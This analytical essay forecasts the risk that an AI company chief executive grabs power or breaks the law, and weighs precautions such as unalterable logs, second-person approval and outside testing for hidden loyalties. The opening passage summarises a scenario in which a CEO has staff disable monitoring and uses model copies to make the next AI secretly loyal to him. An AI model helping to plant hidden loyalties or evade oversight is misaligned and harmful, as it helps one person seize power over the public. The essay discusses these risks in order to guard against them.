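AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional chief executive who does so. He wants a good future for humanity, but he also likes being in control and fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a model that never refuses requests and keeps no logs. He pretends to be running a secret investigation into spies, and gets a few submissive employees to switch off monitoring and give him the access he lacks. Copies of the model then make the company's next AI loyal to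 him, and nobody else finds out.

Members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios, put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 percent, if AI doesn't take over first. The scenario assumes that one company is well ahead, that its developers can give an AI goals more easily than outsiders can check them, and that a power-hungry chief executive acts when he gets the chance. The group leaves readers to decide how doubtful the last assumption is.

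These estimates overlap with Davidson's, but a forecaster shouldn't count them as independent support, because the group says it drew heavily on the report by Davidson and his colleagues. It also thanks all three for their comments.

The estimates also cover every company at once, and Davidson's includes heads of state. As a rough conversion, suppose half of his 10 percent comes from companies and five people are in a position to try. Each then has a 1 percent chance of carrying out a successful coup and, if half of all attempts succeed, a 2 percent chance of attempting one. The starting figures in the table, 1.4 and 2.8 percent, are on either side of that 2 percent. This means only that the example is in line with what a few worried specialists have guessed.

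Deceit gives a leader more opportunity to grab power, because a board can hardly restrain him if it depends on him to tell it what is happening. In the scenario, the chief executive succeeds by lying to his own staff about why he needs access. Suppose that a board that relies on the leader's word would stop 90 percent of attempts by leaders who are usually candid, but only 60 percent of attempts by habitual deceivers. With the weaker link, the chance of a successful power grab is then 0.32 percent before the testimony and 0.78 percent on the middle reading, or about 2.5 times as high.

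If the overseers instead use records that Altman can't alter, and stop 90 percent of attempts by either kind of leader, the chance is 0.14 percent before the testimony and 0.22 percent after it. Better oversight therefore lowers the risk by more than half before the testimony and by nearly three quarters after it. It also makes the argument about whether he is a liar less important. The testimony that he gave directors wrong or incomplete information about safety approvals is therefore most useful as evidence about which kind of oversight OpenAI needs.

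### Legal misconduct needs its own forecast

The forecaster can't reuse these numbers for lawbreaking, because a leader can deceive people legally or break the law openly. The calculation for lawbreaking also starts from a higher base rate, because executives break the law far more often than they try to seize power.

The likelihood ratios change too. An inquiry that looked mainly for crimes deserves more weight here, and complaints about conflicting promises deserve less. The forecaster also has to decide whether to predict that a leader will break the law or that someone will prove that the leader did, since much misconduct never comes to light.

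Suppose that 15 percent of habitual deceivers in this job would commit a serious breach of the law over five years, compared with 5 percent of others. Suppose also that courts or regulators would establish 30 percent of those breaches in that time. On the middle reading, the probability of a breach rises from 7 to 11 percent, and the probability of a breach that courts or regulators establish rises from 2.1 to 3.4 percent.

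A question about established breaches has a great advantage, which is that somebody can check the answer. For example:

*Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will a US court enter a judgment, or a US regulator issue a final order, finding that Sam Altman personally violated a law or breached a legal duty in his work for OpenAI?*

The rules need to cover awkward cases in advance. A settlement without an admission counts as No, and so does a finding against OpenAI alone. A judgment under appeal counts as Yes unless a higher court has reversed it by the closing date. Under these rules, Musk's 2018 settlement over his tweet about taking Tesla private would not have counted as a Yes on a similar question about him.

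For Altman, the forecaster would also have to consider pending cases. For example, Musk's appeal could revive the charity claims, and a judgment on them could resolve the question as Yes without showing that Altman lied to anyone. The closing date lowers the probability of a Yes, because a large case that begins in 2029 might not finish in time.

Such a question is much harder to write about a power grab. People would disagree about whether a particular use of influence was illegitimate, and failed attempts might stay secret. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive holds government posts and rules through a president who keeps the title, so a question about whether he became head of state would resolve as No. Forecasters will probably never learn how accurate their estimates of a power grab were, which is another reason to treat those estimates as tentative.

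### Who would run the company instead?

A high risk estimate for one leader is a reason to remove him only if his replacement would be better. Sutskever was pessimistic about this when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him near the end of his deposition. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that, with very few exceptions, the person in charge of artificial general intelligence will probably be "very good with the way of power". He compared choosing such a person to choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard, but not impossible, for a saint to get the job, and that it was worth trying.

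He had tried to remove Altman and then voted to bring him back, so he may have been explaining his own disappointment. But the reasoning doesn't depend on his word. People who dislike struggles over control tend to lose them or leave, and the 2017 struggle at OpenAI was over control. Someone can be good at gaining power without abusing it, so his remark doesn't mean that every likely leader would attempt a power grab.

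If he is right, the prior for any head of such a company should probably be higher than 20 percent, because the competition for these jobs favours people who can manoeuvre. The present leader's risk should also be closer to his replacement's than to that of an ordinary decent person.

The table shows how much removing the hypothetical leader would lower the risk under the middle reading, in which he is 62 percent likely to be a habitual deceiver.

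| Chance that the replacement is a habitual deceiver | Fall in risk, weaker link | Fall in risk, stronger link |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.8 percentage points | 3.8 percentage points |
| 40 percent | 0.4 percentage points | 2.0 percentage points |
| 62 percent | None | None |

The person who gains a dismissed leader's power may not be his successor in the job. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Either would have moved the power that went with Altman's job to another company. When a dismissal wrecks a company, the dismissed leader should be compared with the heads of its competitors, who would gain customers and researchers and might get further ahead of everybody else.

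For the same reason, testimony about one leader is hard to use without testimony about the others. If a forecaster gives the hypothetical leader 62 percent and an unexamined rival 20 percent, part of the gap reflects how closely each has been investigated. The rival's figure could rise a good deal if reporters interviewed a hundred of his colleagues.

### How probable does the danger have to be?

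None of the estimates in the power-grab table reaches 10 percent, and a civil court would reject a claim with odds like that. But a court decides whether to hold somebody responsible for what he has done. A board or a regulator that wants to prevent something has to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would avert. The precaution is worth taking if:

probability of an attempt > cost of the precaution ÷ (harm from an attempt × share of that harm it prevents)

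An AI company might spend $1 billion over ten years to keep logs that its chief executive can't switch off, require a second person to approve changes to how it trains its models, and pay outsiders to test those models for hidden loyalties. An attempted power grab might do $1 trillion of harm on average, counting the chance that it fails. If the measures would prevent a quarter of that harm, they are worth their cost when the probability of an attempt during those ten years is above a threshold of $1 billion ÷ ($1 trillion × 0.25), or 0.4 percent.

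The hypothetical leader's estimated risk was already 1.4 percent before anyone testified against him. So the company should adopt the package whichever reading of the testimony is right, and even for a leader everyone trusts.

The case for removing him, by contrast, depends on both the choice of witnesses and the strength of the link between deceit and power. Suppose removal would cost $20 billion in disruption and lost staff, and his replacement would have a 20 percent chance of being a habitual deceiver. On the middle reading, removal would avert about $8 billion of expected harm with the weaker link and $38 billion with the stronger one. On the sceptical reading, it would avert less than $3 billion even with the stronger link. Anyone arguing for his removal therefore has to defend specific values for both.

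Testimony is worth gathering when it could move an estimate across the threshold for some decision. If a measure is worth taking once the risk reaches 1 percent, the difference between 1.5 and 2.9 percent doesn't affect the decision. If it is worth taking only at 5 percent, the decision depends on how strong the link is, because with the weaker link no reading of the testimony raises the estimate to 5 percent.

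Governments already take precautions of this kind without accusing anybody or needing to think that misconduct is likely. For a top-secret clearance, as Althaus and Baumann note, investigators interview an applicant's former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, review medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph. That would be outrageous for a routine job, but people accept it for a clearance because of the harm a bad appointment could do.

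Some measures that suit an AI company are more ordinary. Davidson recommends keeping the staff who train a model away from the code used to test it, so that nobody can teach the model to pass the tests. The AI Futures Project wants no single person to understand the whole monitoring system and the rules on access to apply even to the chief executive. These rules also protect honest leaders, who can point to the logs when a rival accuses them.

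If the assumed harm is $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the threshold for the package falls to 0.004 percent, and a large enough figure would seem to justify almost any precaution. But if the stakes are that high, a bad precaution could also do more harm. A government that took control of an AI company to restrain its chief executive might give a president the same opportunity to seize power. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could be safer than the present arrangements, which he thinks are very poor, but he would prefer several regulated companies. Althaus and Baumann worry that governments could use tests for malevolence to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

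The calculation has to include the risk that a precaution creates. If putting a company under one official's control lowered the risk from its chief executive by 1 percentage point but raised the risk from the official by 2, it would be a mistake however large the potential harm. Logs and second signatures are better precautions because they give nobody new power. Forcing out a leader or penalizing an unproven lie is worse because a mistake could punish an innocent person.
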